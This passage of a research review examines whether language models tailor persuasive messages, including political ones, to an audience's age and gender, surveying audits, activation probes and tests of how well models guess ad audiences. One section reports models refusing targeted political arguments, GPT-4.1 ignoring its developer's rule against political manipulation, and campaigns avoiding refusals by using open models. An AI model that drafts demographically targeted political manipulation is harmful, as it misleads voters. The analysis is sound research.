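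The results also depend on how a researcher asks. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked for the probability of each answer, rather than one answer from one imagined person, the overall distributions came much closer to the real ones, though the differences between groups were still exaggerated. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) likewise cites evidence that models are better at describing a group's opinions than at simulating its members. This matters for persuasion because asking for one message to "a woman over 65" is more like asking for one answer than asking for probabilities. A model that could correctly report that older women are divided on wind power may still write to all of them as if they were the same stereotypical grandmother.

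More information about each person can restore some variety. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated people varied more when their prompts included real survey answers than when they included demographics alone. But even "digital twins", which are detailed simulations of particular people, don't yet replicate those people's views, according to a study described in Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (*Science News*, 2026).

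### Age and gender inside the model

Researchers look for a representation of age or gender inside a model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama to generate thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or social class. Then they trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the user's attribute from the activations. The best probes were right 98% of the time for age, with four categories, and 94% for gender.

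The probes' accuracy may not show that the model keeps track of who the user is, because the attribute may just be obvious from the conversation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short sequences of words and characters from the same conversations, without using the model's activations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The conversations were written to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues had argued that their probes detected more than the words themselves, because accuracy generally rose in later layers of the network. Garg's result weakens that argument, because a classifier using only the text reached about the same final accuracy.

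Changing the activations is a stronger test. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained a second set of probes and used each one to find a direction, v, in the space of activations that corresponds to an attribute. While the model was answering a question, they replaced the activations x in ten of its layers with

x + 8v

which pushed them towards, for example, "older adult" or "adolescent". They asked 30 questions per attribute, choosing ones whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then read each pair of answers and tried to match them to the attributes. It succeeded for all 30 questions on age and 93% of those on gender. In one case, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers pushed the activations towards low social class, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

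These interventions, which Garg didn't test, are good evidence that something inside the model links a group to what the model writes. But an association between the two is enough to explain the results. GPT-4 judged whether an answer seemed to fit an older adult, and a stereotyped answer would do very well on that test. Nobody measured whether older adults found the answers better or more convincing. The attribute also belonged to the person typing. In demographic conditioning, the user is typically a campaign worker, and the prompt describes someone else, the woman over 65. The model may use the same internal direction for both, but these experiments don't test that.

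A user's wording may also leave a stronger trace in a model's activations than an explicit label does. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes on a small Llama model to distinguish requests with wording typical of women from requests with wording typical of men, and to identify the gender of the name at the end. The probes were right 98.8% of the time for the wording and 71.7% for the name, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this gap may exist because the method averaged activations over the whole text, so a single name had little effect on the average.

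### Predicting which argument will persuade whom

A model of the group's response should also be able to predict persuasion. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used records from a debating website where voters had given their demographics and their views on major issues. Language models were given a debate on abortion, gay marriage or capital punishment and a description of one voter, then asked which side that person would agree with afterwards (for, against or neither). GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for people recruited online and 33.3% for guessing.

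That advantage is small, and it may not come from judging the arguments. Most people leave a debate about abortion with the view they brought to it, so a model can often succeed by guessing a voter's original opinion. To test whether targeting helps, a researcher would need to know whether the model can predict *changes* of opinion and whether those changes differ between groups.

*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) compared how real and simulated people judged rumours after reading arguments for and against them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, GPT-3.5's simulated people scored 0.41 against the real ones, and those of the newer Qwen 2.5 scored 0.03. Both real and simulated men identified true and false rumours better than women did, but the main condition had only two participants per demographic group, far too few to establish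 a difference between men and women in general.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used a much larger experiment, in which 59,508 people in 62 countries read one of 11 climate messages or none. Three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received each participant's profile and the same message, and predicted the person's climate beliefs, support for climate policies, and performance in a task that planted up to eight trees. Li and Ji checked how close the predictions were to the real responses and how well the models estimated the effect of each message, meaning the difference between people who had read it and people who had not.

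A model can describe a group's opinions well and still be wrong about how a message affects them. The models' simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those from ordinary regressions fitted to human data, but their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice as much as the regressions'. The estimated effects were hardly more likely to be accurate in countries where the simulated answers were realistic. Giving the models real answers from similar people as examples made the simulated answers more realistic, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Prompting the models to first work through a person's values and beliefs improved the estimated effects in eight of nine cases.

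Larger models may predict effects better. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, discusses a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar that suggests GPT-4 can predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Li and Ji cite work in which models got the direction and ranking of effects right but exaggerated their size. Those abilities would help a campaign choose one good message for everyone, but not necessarily a different one for each group.

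### Persuading without working out what the listener believes

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, finds out what someone wants before trying to persuade them. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, and the target lacks some of the facts. The target switches to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but prefers a different one if it learns everything, so the persuader has to choose carefully what to reveal.

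In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other this was hidden, and the persuader had to ask or work it out. The target was either a program that only ever responded to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own values. The table gives the share of games in which the persuader succeeded:

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, shown | Human persuaders, hidden | Human persuaders, shown |
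|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the target's beliefs. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, even though it asked few questions. When people's own values were hidden from it, o3 asked about their values or knowledge 0.6 times per game and revealed 5.1 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.3 times and revealed 2.6. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between what people say they want and what tends to appeal to them, and doesn't understand how beliefs cause choices. They acknowledge that poor planning or memory could also explain its failure against the program. Some results are uncertain, including the 94%, which comes from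 only 18 games.

A request for a message to a woman over 65 gives the model even less information than the hidden condition did, because the model can't ask her anything and her age and gender reveal little about what she knows or values. The o3 results suggest that a model can still be persuasive by supplying many facts and arguments. If so, a successful message to an older woman isn't evidence that the model understood older women, since the same message might also have persuaded a younger man.

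### No record of who responded

A language model's training text contains a vast number of messages, but few come with a record of who read them and what effect they had. The text can include both an advertisement that older women ignored and one that raised a lot of money, and a model can learn to predict the words of both without any information about their results. Marketing case studies do include results, but companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, and the results may not be broken down by age or gender.

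Even a modest record of real people's choices can be more useful than general training. Rescala and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the voters' traits and their actual positions before the debates. It predicted other voters' positions correctly 58% of the time, compared with about 43% for the best language model, which had only the descriptions. A company can give a language model such a record, for example by training it on clicks, but the model that answers a campaign's prompt doesn't normally receive data on whether anyone was persuaded.

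## What changes in the text when the named group changes

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam gave three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1) the same writing task many times and changed the group named in the prompt. Half of the shortest prompts asked for a "clean-energy" message supporting renewable sources, and the other half for a "pro-energy" message supporting oil, gas, coal and fracking.

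These short prompts give only an age band, a gender and a position, which makes 16 combinations. Each of the three models wrote one message per combination, 48 in total. Longer prompts add one of five American regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. With five themes for pro-energy and six for clean energy, there are 440 combinations of these longer prompts, and the models wrote 1,320 messages from them.

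Some messages differ mainly because the model copied wording from the prompt. Mistral addressed one appeal to "Southeast women aged 25–44" and began another with "Men aged 45–64, pragmatism values results", where pragmatism was the assigned theme. Llama greeted "Northeast ladies 65+". The copied wording does make the messages different, but a human copywriter would probably delete it.

### Counting words

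Islam listed words in nine categories to look for stereotypes. *Agentic* words are about control, achievement and assertion, such as "confident" and "independent". *Communal* words are about warmth, care and relationships, such as "kind" and "caring". Another category, "personal", includes "home", "family" and "wife".

Islam compared the categories using an *odds ratio*. Let Eₘ be the number of words from one category in the messages for men, and Tₘ the number from all nine categories. E_f and T_f are the same counts for women. Then

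odds ratio = [(Eₘ + 1) ÷ (Tₘ − Eₘ + 1)] ÷ [(E_f + 1) ÷ (T_f − E_f + 1)]

A ratio above 1 means the category is more typical of messages for men, and a ratio below 1 means it is more typical of messages for women. Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero.

The paper illustrates the formula with an invented example in which "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives for men and 10 of 600 for women. It gives the answer as 2.47, as does the version published in July 2026, but (26 ÷ 476) ÷ (11 ÷ 591) is about 2.93. The error doesn't affect any of the results because the example is invented.

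These are the ratios for six of the nine categories, from the short prompts:

| Category | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 | Mistral-Large-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 4.03 | 1.44 | 4.20 |
| Personal | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Ability | 0.33 | 2.66 | 1.14 |
| Communal | 1.14 | 0.43 | 1.12 |
| Professional | 1.15 | 0.43 | 3.58 |
| Leadership | 1.70 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

All three models used agentic words more for men and personal words more for women. The other categories were less consistent. GPT-4o's messages tended to use words about ability more for women, and Llama's more for men. Only Llama's messages used communal words clearly more for women.

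Each ratio comes from eight messages for men and eight for women, or roughly 400 words for each gender, which Islam considered too little for significance tests. With so few words, a category may never appear for either gender, and the formula then gives a misleading ratio other than 1 whenever the two totals differ. GPT-4o has the same ratio, 1.14, for communal words and for "standout" words such as "exceptional", perhaps because it used neither.

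The ratios for age have a more serious problem. Islam compares each of the four age bands with the other three combined. Words about warmth have a ratio above 1 for every age band in all three models, and the ratio reaches 12.1 for GPT-4o's messages to people aged 45 to 64. But no kind of word can be more common in every group than in the other groups combined. Adding 1 to small counts can raise the ratios a little, but not nearly this much, so the figures probably come from some other calculation. Islam also writes that warmth is highest for people over 65, but in all three models the printed ratio is higher for people aged 45 to 64. Without the original counts, these figures are weak evidence about age.

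### Vocabulary, formality and emotion

The longer prompts produced enough text to compare individual words. Llama's most typical nouns for men included "gentleman", "guy", "dude" and "bro", and those for women included "mother", "sister", "belle" and "lady". Many of these were only ways of addressing the reader. GPT-4o's adjectives fit stereotypes more closely, with "smart" and "iconic" for men and "warm" and "beloved" for women, but one of its most typical nouns for men was "grandkid".

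Islam then used word embeddings to test whether the words typical of men were closer in meaning to words about careers and power, and the words typical of women closer to words about family and support. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. All 12 scores for gender are in the stereotyped direction. They range from 0.004, which is practically zero, to 0.218, and Islam doesn't report whether any is statistically significant.

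A separate program rated how formal each message was. Llama wrote significantly more formally for women than for men, while the other two models showed no significant difference. All three models wrote less formally for people aged 18 to 24 than for every older group, the audit's most consistent result on age.

Another program estimated which of 27 emotions each message expressed, or whether it was neutral. Llama's messages about future generations scored an average of 0.31 for caring when written for women and 0.15 when written for men. GPT-4o's messages supporting climate policy scored higher on optimism when written for women (0.28 against 0.19) and higher on approval when written for men (0.46 against 0.37).

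Each of these averages comes from 20 messages. With 28 categories, three models and two themes, there are 168 possible comparisons between men and women, and about eight would be significant by chance. Islam lists 25 significant differences, so some are probably real. Several of the 25 are too small for a reader to notice, such as a sadness score of 0.002 instead of 0.001.

### The Persuasion Bias Index

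To measure how forcefully a message is written, Islam created the *Persuasion Bias Index*. It adds three scores:

- agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)
- certainty = (certainty markers − hedges) ÷ (certainty markers + hedges)
- imperatives = 0.1 × number of commands

The agency score uses a published dictionary that rates how much control a verb gives its subject. Certainty markers include "will" and "must", and hedges include "might", "perhaps" and "can".

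GPT-4o's message for the woman over 65 shows how the index works. The scored verbs, such as "means" in "Renewable energy means cleaner air", all count as low-agency, so agency is −1. The only marker of certainty or doubt is "can", in "we can ensure a sustainable world", so certainty is also −1. The two commands, "embrace" and "join", add 0.2. The total is −1.8, among the lowest scores for any message. The message for the young man scores 0.33 for agency, 1 for certainty because of the word "will", and 0.2 for two commands, for a total of 1.53.

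Some of the scoring is questionable. The index treats "Together, we can", a common way to encourage people, as a sign of doubt, and it counts "Shall we?", at the end of a Mistral message about fishing trips, as certainty. The software also mistakes some nouns for verbs. Mistral's message about saving money and the planet, written for a woman over 65, scores 2.3, one of the highest results. One point of that is for agency, and the word highlighted as a high-agency verb is the noun "changes" in "You've seen changes".

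The index was higher for men in all three models, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Llama. The table separates the three scores' contributions to the difference:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 | Mistral-Large-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average index, messages for women | 0.335 | −0.006 | 0.165 |
| Average index, messages for men | 0.562 | 0.119 | 0.229 |
| Difference | 0.228 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
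| Part due to agency | 0.120 | −0.009 | −0.039 |
| Part due to certainty | 0.123 | 0.141 | 0.123 |
| Part due to imperatives | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.020 |

The paper doesn't report this breakdown, and its published averages seem at first to contradict the index. For GPT-4o's messages to women, it gives averages of 0.423 for agency, −0.186 for certainty and 2.35 commands. These should give an index of 0.471 instead of 0.335.

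The explanation is that many messages contain no verb from the agency dictionary. Islam reports agency scores for 298 of 440 messages for GPT-4o, 241 for Mistral and only 70 for Llama. The printed agency averages leave out messages without a score, while the index seems to count them as zero. If 149 of GPT-4o's 220 messages for women have a score, the agency contribution falls from 0.423 to 0.286, and the sum is exactly 0.335. The same method reproduces the index for both genders in all three models.

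Certainty is therefore the only part of the index that is consistently higher for men, by a modest and nearly equal amount in each model. In GPT-4o's messages for women, the scores are equivalent to 41 more hedged messages than certain ones out of 220, compared with 14 more for men. Hedges outnumber certainty markers for both genders, so "less hedged" describes the messages for men more accurately than "assertive".

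Even the lower certainty score for women may depend on one word, "can". If the models wrote "together, we can" more often for women, the score would reflect an appeal to joint action, which is communal language, and not a lack of confidence. The phrase appears in several of the low-scoring examples for women, but Islam chose those examples for their scores. Recalculating the index without "can" would settle the question. All three models also used slightly more commands for women, and the difference was significant for Mistral, which goes against the idea that the models are more forceful with men.

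Age has no consistent effect on the index. GPT-4o and Llama scored highest when writing for people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral when writing for people over 65. No model scored highest for the youngest group, although Islam's summary describes messages for young people as more assertive.

### Does context make the differences larger?

Islam concludes that adding a theme and region "substantially" amplifies the differences between groups. The audit doesn't test this directly, because it uses different measures for the two sets of messages. Islam scored formality, emotion and the Persuasion Bias Index only for messages from the longer prompts, which included a theme and region, and calculated word-category ratios only for messages from the short prompts. The longer prompts also produced 27 times as many messages, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect.

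More context could also make the differences smaller. A 50-word message that has to mention the Midwest and animals has less room for remarks about the reader's age. A researcher could test this by generating 440 messages per model from the short prompts and scoring both sets the same way. Islam's conference slides make the more cautious claim that the longer prompts allow "stronger audits".

The audit also has only one message for each combination, so a difference between any two messages, such as those for a man and a woman over 65 in the Midwest, could be chance. This is less of a problem for averages over 220 messages. The audit has no messages written by people. It also has none for an unspecified reader, so when GPT-4o hedges more for women, it could be softening its usual style for them or making it firmer for men.

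The Persuasion Bias Index doesn't measure persuasion. Islam acknowledges that nobody tested whether the messages changed beliefs or behaviour, but still describes the higher scores for men as greater "persuasive intensity". A reader may well find a warm, hedged invitation more persuasive than a string of commands.

### Thirteen models and 300 requests

Pauli and colleagues gave 13 models paired prompts, which make differences easier to detect. They had GPT-4.1 write 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments, and made a "female" and a "male" version of each. The instructions described the models as skilled at persuading "different target groups", which may have encouraged them to tailor their text more than they would for an ordinary user.

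One request was for a message asking a sibling to learn a language together. Llama-3.3 called learning a language a "game-changer" for careers and travel when the sibling was a brother, but wrote about "quality time together" when the sibling was a sister.

Pauli and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to compare the two texts in each pair on 19 categories:

- three classical appeals: logic, emotion and credibility
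- six principles of influence: reciprocity, commitment, liking, authority, scarcity and social proof
- agentic and communal orientation
- three goals: completing a task, maintaining a relationship and protecting someone's image
- five tones: direct, polite, formal, playful and affectionate

For each category, the judge gave a score from 3, if the first text had much more of it, to −3, if the second did. Because judges can favour whichever text comes first, it scored each pair again in the opposite order. The final score is

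ε = ½ (εₐ − ε_b)

where εₐ is the score with the text for a woman first and ε_b is the score with it second. For example, if the judge gives 2 for affection in the first order and −1 in the second, the final score is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5 towards the woman's text. The average of ε over all requests is the difference for that category, D. Adding up the sizes of all 19 differences, ignoring their signs, gives the model's overall gender gap:

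G = |D₁| + |D₂| + … + |D₁₉|

The differences were in much the same direction across the models. Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, emotional and communal, with more emphasis on relationships and likeability. Texts for men tended to be more direct, logical, agentic and focused on completing the task.

The political arguments differ in substance as well as tone. Arguing against a carbon tax, Llama-3.3 wrote to women about household budgets and single mothers, and to men about job losses in male-dominated industries. Arguing for a voting age of 16, it mentioned reproductive rights when writing to women, and when writing to men it mentioned that many 16-year-olds already work and pay taxes. Across all its arguments, it used "innovation" 27 times for men and twice for women, and "child" 31 times for women and four times for men. This kind of choice is harder to see with Islam's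 longer prompts, because they assigned the theme.

Llama also used an explicitly gendered word in more of the arguments it wrote for women (98%) than of those it wrote for men (73%). In personal messages, the figures were only 11% for women and 13% for men.

### Larger gaps in some newer models

For personal messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger gender gap than GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company. This is evidence against the idea that newer models automatically treat men and women more alike. Text length didn't significantly predict the size of the gap across the 13 models, even though longer texts give a judge more to compare.

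The size of G is hard to interpret on its own. Random differences between two texts can cancel out in each category's average, but any difference that remains increases G because the formula ignores the sign. G would therefore be above zero even for a model whose answers didn't depend on gender. Comparing two answers to the same prompt would show how much of G is due to chance. The categories also overlap, so one affectionate sentence may count towards affection, liking, emotion and communal orientation.

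In another experiment, Pauli and colleagues added a reason to each request for a personal message, using either "because" or "pretending that" to make the sender's motive honest or dishonest. Some models' style didn't change significantly. For Llama-3.3, the judge found no difference in any category for 23% of these pairs, compared with 6% of the pairs that differed in gender. These results are a partial check on the method, showing that it doesn't find large differences after every change to the prompt. They also suggest that the reader's gender affects Llama's style more than the sender's honesty does.

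The researchers also instructed GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, to answer in 15 other languages, but kept the prompts in English. The differences mostly followed the same pattern in every language, though their size varied. Chinese had a larger gap than every other language except English. The size of the gap wasn't related to gender inequality in the countries where people speak the language.

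To check the judge, the researchers translated the answers into English and scored them again. The gap usually changed by 2% to 14%, but for Vietnamese it changed by about half. Since GPT-5-mini was the only model they tested this way, the results may not apply to models from other companies.

### Refusals

All 13 models wrote every personal message, but three often refused to write political arguments for a named gender:

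| Model | Refused, female audience | Refused, male audience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |

The other nine models refused at most 1.3% of the time. Pauli and colleagues left out the three models with high refusal rates when they analysed the arguments, so those results cover ten models.

The refusals may follow from the companies' rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, commits the company to not letting people use them for targeted manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. thezvi's list of the document's rules, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, includes one against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". But a model may not follow its developer's rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of whether models obey their developers'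 published rules, gave GPT-4.1 an average of 79% for following OpenAI's, with lower scores for avoiding political manipulation. This is consistent with Pauli and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4.1 never refused.

OpenAI had trouble enforcing such a rule earlier as well. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a Washington Post investigation that tried prompts such as a request for a message urging "suburban women in their 40s" to vote for Trump. At the time, OpenAI's policies banned campaign material for specific demographics, but the company didn't appear to enforce the ban.

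Pauli and colleagues didn't test the political requests without a named audience, so some of GPT-5's refusals may have been reactions to the topic and not to the targeting. The named audience did make a difference, since GPT-5 refused 127 of the 150 requests naming women and 104 of the 150 naming men. Perhaps it treats women as needing more protection from manipulation, but the experiment doesn't test this.

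A refusal is a form of differentiation that an analysis of finished texts can't detect. Campaigns can easily avoid refusals by using the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the experiment, which anyone can download and which almost never refused.

### Can a language model judge stereotypes?

GPT-4o was trained on much the same kind of text as the models it was judging. If it associates women with warmth, it might rate a message as warmer because it recognises that the message is for a woman.

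*The Face of Persuasion* (2025) describes a related bias in judgements of advertising images. Researchers made versions of the same ad that differed only in the race and gender of the central person, and asked AI models to choose the more persuasive one. Models that could see the images consistently favoured White people, often giving reasons such as their elegance. Persuasiveness is more subjective than politeness or directness, so the bias may be weaker in Pauli and colleagues' experiment, but it could still be there.

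Pauli and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, the judge, was simply reacting to explicit gender words. They replaced these words in Llama-3.3's answers with neutral ones, such as "human" for "woman", and had GPT-4o score the texts again. The pattern across the 19 categories barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean that the categories kept exactly the same order. This rules out a simple reaction to the word "woman", but a judge could still infer the audience from a mention of reproductive rights. Scores from a second judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, mostly agreed with GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments, but the second judge could share the same stereotypes.

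In the best check, seven volunteers compared the personal messages and 11 paid workers compared the arguments, without being asked about gender. They chose the text for women as warmer or more emotional significantly more often, and the text for men as more practical or direct. The difference is therefore real on average, but subtle enough that readers often disagreed about individual pairs. Their agreement was as low as 0.09 for some sets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

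Islam's word counts don't depend on an AI judge, so they are separate evidence, but they only partly agree with Pauli and colleagues' results. In both studies, messages for women used softer language. But Islam found slightly more commands in messages for women, while Pauli and colleagues' AI judge rated messages for men as more direct. The results may differ because a phrase such as "Join us today!" is grammatically a command but reads as a friendly invitation.

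### Income, education and other attributes

The savings slogans that Yilmaz and Ashqar collected from ChatGPT cover more attributes, including marital status, income and education. Some of the slogans were for "any individual", which gives a baseline that the other two studies lack. A researcher can use it to see whether the slogans for women or for men differ more from what the model writes by default.

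The results are hard to trust. Yilmaz and Ashqar counted words in four categories and compared how often they appeared for different groups. The ratios between groups are nearly the same in all four categories. If ChatGPT were following stereotypes, some kinds of words should be more common for one group and other kinds for another. The similarity suggests that something else affected all the counts, such as differences in the amount of text. The paper's description of the results for financial terms also contradicts its table. The individual slogans show that ChatGPT sometimes produces a crude stereotype, but they don't show how often.

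The evidence for differentiation is much stronger for gender than for anything else. It comes from paired comparisons of 13 models, with support from human readers and word counts, although the newest of those models date from August 2025. For age, the strongest evidence is that three older models write less formally to people under 25. None of these studies analysed age and gender in combination, so although the word "woman" will probably make the message to the "woman over 65" warmer, the effect of adding "over 65" is still mostly a guess.

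## Whether the model's choices match those of real campaigns

Islam and Goldwasser came closest to testing whether a model's choices match those of real campaigns. In their study of climate ads on Meta, they reversed the task by giving a model real ads and asking it to guess the audience.

### Guessing who saw an ad

The study started with 21,372 English-language climate ads that ran in the United States between January 2021 and January 2022. Meta's public archive gives the gender, age and location of the people who saw each ad. Islam and Goldwasser kept only the ads whose viewers were all of one gender or all in one age band, which left 227 ads, or about 1%.

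They gave the text of each ad to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The prompt told it to choose the most probable group, didn't allow "both" as an answer, and asked for an explanation in 20 words. It was right for 88.55% of the ads:

| Who saw the ad | Ads | Correct guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only women | 59 | 56 | 94.92% |
| Only men | 47 | 40 | 85.10% |
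| Only ages 18–24 | 25 | 22 | 88.00% |
| Only ages 25–44 | 82 | 75 | 91.46% |
| Only ages 45–64 | 8 | 6 | 75.00% |
| Only ages 65+ | 6 | 2 | 33.33% |

One row contains a small error. The paper lists eight wrong guesses for ages 25 to 44, but these and the 75 correct ones add up to 83 ads, not 82. The accuracy it gives for age elsewhere implies 74 correct guesses, so the overall figure is probably 88.1%.

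The gap between women and men could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is statistically significant, even though the oldest group has only six ads. The model guessed "65+" for two of the 121 age ads.

Islam and Goldwasser compared o1-preview with two other large models, with BERT, a much smaller language model, and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The last row below is a further comparison, calculated from their counts:

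| Method | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.6% | 86.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3 | 80.2% | 58.7% |
| BERT | 72% | 70% |
| Word frequencies | 69% | 73% |
| Always guessing the largest group | 55.7% | 67.8% |

The paper compares the age results with random guessing among four bands, which would be right 25% of the time. But 68% of the ads in the age test had reached only people aged 25 to 44, so always giving that answer would be right more often than Llama 3 was. The o1-preview result is still well above 68%, but its result for gender is more impressive because the gender groups are of similar size.

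### What an ad's audience reveals about the advertiser

If only women saw an ad, the advertiser may have limited it to women, or Meta's software may have shown it mainly to them, as it did with Ali and colleagues' cosmetics ad.

The chance that such a skew produces an entirely female audience falls as the number of viewers grows. Suppose Meta's software shows an ad to women nine times out of ten. If 20 people see it, the chance that all of them are women is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 200 viewers, the chance is less than one in a billion. A single-gender audience is therefore strong evidence of a gender setting only if it is large, and the study's filter as described has no minimum audience size.

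*Evolution of Digital Advertising Strategies during the 2020 US Presidential Primary* (2020) makes a similar argument about location. Of 571,705 ads from presidential campaigns, 45% reached people in only one state. Facebook's software is unlikely to decide by itself that an ad is relevant only in Iowa, so the campaigns must have set the location. The paper still calls delivery figures a proxy for targeting.

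Less extreme audiences are much harder to interpret. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compares the targeting settings of 81,549 ads from the 2021 German election with the audiences they reached. Ads by the far-right AfD reached 12.9% more men than the party had targeted. The Greens' ads reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men than targeted. A researcher with only the audience figures would have overestimated how differently the two parties were targeting men and women.

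The pattern also appears when advertisers don't target by gender. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, analysed over 110,000 such ads from the 2024 European elections. Men's share of the audience minus women's was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties, after adjusting for the ads' content, age targeting and other factors. This is equivalent to men making up about 53% of the audience instead of 50%. Differences between the ads that the study didn't adjust for may contribute to this result, but the advertisers' gender settings can't.

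So some of o1-preview's correct guesses may show that it classifies ads the way Meta's software does. If both classify an ad about children as one for women, the guess will count as correct even if the advertiser wanted to reach everybody.

### Better records of targeting

Researchers used to have little choice but to work from audience data. *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019) reports that Facebook's early archive left out the targeting. The study filled part of the gap with data from ProPublica, whose volunteers had installed a browser plugin that collected Facebook's answers to "Why am I seeing this?" In ProPublica's data, 92% of the ads had an age or gender setting, though an age setting can be as loose as "18 and over".

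The weekly records that Sapiezynski and colleagues used don't link an advertiser's settings to individual ads, but Meta has since released an Ad Targeting Dataset that does. According to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), it gives the location, age, gender and language that the advertiser chose for each ad on social issues, elections or politics since August 2020. Islam and Goldwasser's ads ran within this period, so someone with access to the dataset could check how many of the 227 advertisers had limited to the group that saw them.

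Even a confirmed gender setting wouldn't prove that the advertiser wrote the text for that gender. An advertiser that wants to reach men and women equally may run the same text as two ads, one for each, and an archive would then contain one ad "for women" and one "for men."

The women's and men's ads may also come from different organisations. In the study's examples, the pledge for children's future and the promotion of propane for rural homes are separate messages with different purposes, so a model can tell them apart without knowing how one campaign adapts its argument. *How Do US Congress Members Advertise Climate Change* (2023) found that climate ads by politicians of each party reached much the same mix of ages and genders as their other ads. This suggests that an ad's audience may depend more on the advertiser than on the ad's climate message.

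### Themes from the model's explanations

Islam and Goldwasser also wanted to know which themes campaigns used for each group. They had a language model summarise the explanations that o1-preview had given for its correct guesses, and two experts checked the results:

| Audience | Themes |
|---|---|
| Women | Children and caregiving, the environment, social welfare, empathy, women's leadership, health |
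| Men | Technology, money, property, "traditional male activities", infrastructure and politics, scepticism |
| 18–24 | Activism, bold climate action, immediate change |
| 25–44 | Sustainability, careers, disposable income, parenthood |
| 45–64 | Home ownership, the economy, voting |
| 65+ | Health and safety |

These themes come from what o1-preview wrote about the ads, so they show what it associates with each group as well as what the ads contain. For instance, it guessed that an ad about wind turbines creating habitats for fish was aimed at men because men might be interested in fishing, though the ad doesn't mention fishing. If it had guessed women, it could have pointed to concern for the environment, which is one of its themes for women.

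Leaving out the wrong guesses makes the themes look more stereotypical than the ads were. The entry for people over 65 is based on only two explanations, one about fitness programmes for seniors and one about COVID-19. The other four ads that only this group saw included one for a climate science centre and one that began "Tell Rep. Schrader: Now is the time to go big on climate". The model guessed that both were for young adults. If the summary had covered all six ads, climate action would have been a theme for older people too.

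Some of the errors on gender follow the same pattern. Only men saw an ad for a perfume made from captured carbon dioxide, but o1-preview predicted a female audience because of the fig leaf and musk. Only women saw an ad about Illinois farm families, but the model predicted a male audience because farming is a traditionally male field. Both predictions followed stereotypes and were wrong about who saw the ads. They may still have been right about whom the advertisers meant to reach, since the viewers are only a proxy for that.

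### Recognising a targeted ad is easier than writing one

To recognize which group an ad targets, a model has to estimate p(group | text), the probability of each group given the finished ad. To write an ad, it has to choose among all possible texts according to p(text | group). Bayes' theorem connects the two, but a model that is good at recognizing target groups can still write very differently from a campaign.

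Suppose a campaign runs equal numbers of ads for women and for men, and mentions children in 30% of the ads for women and 3% of the ads for men. The rest are about heating bills. A model that guesses "women" whenever an ad mentions children will be right for 91% of those ads (30 ÷ 33). When the same model writes ads for women, it might mention children in 90% of them, three times as often as the campaign does. Its ads would reflect how the campaign's ads for women differ from those for men, but not that most of the ads for women are about heating bills.

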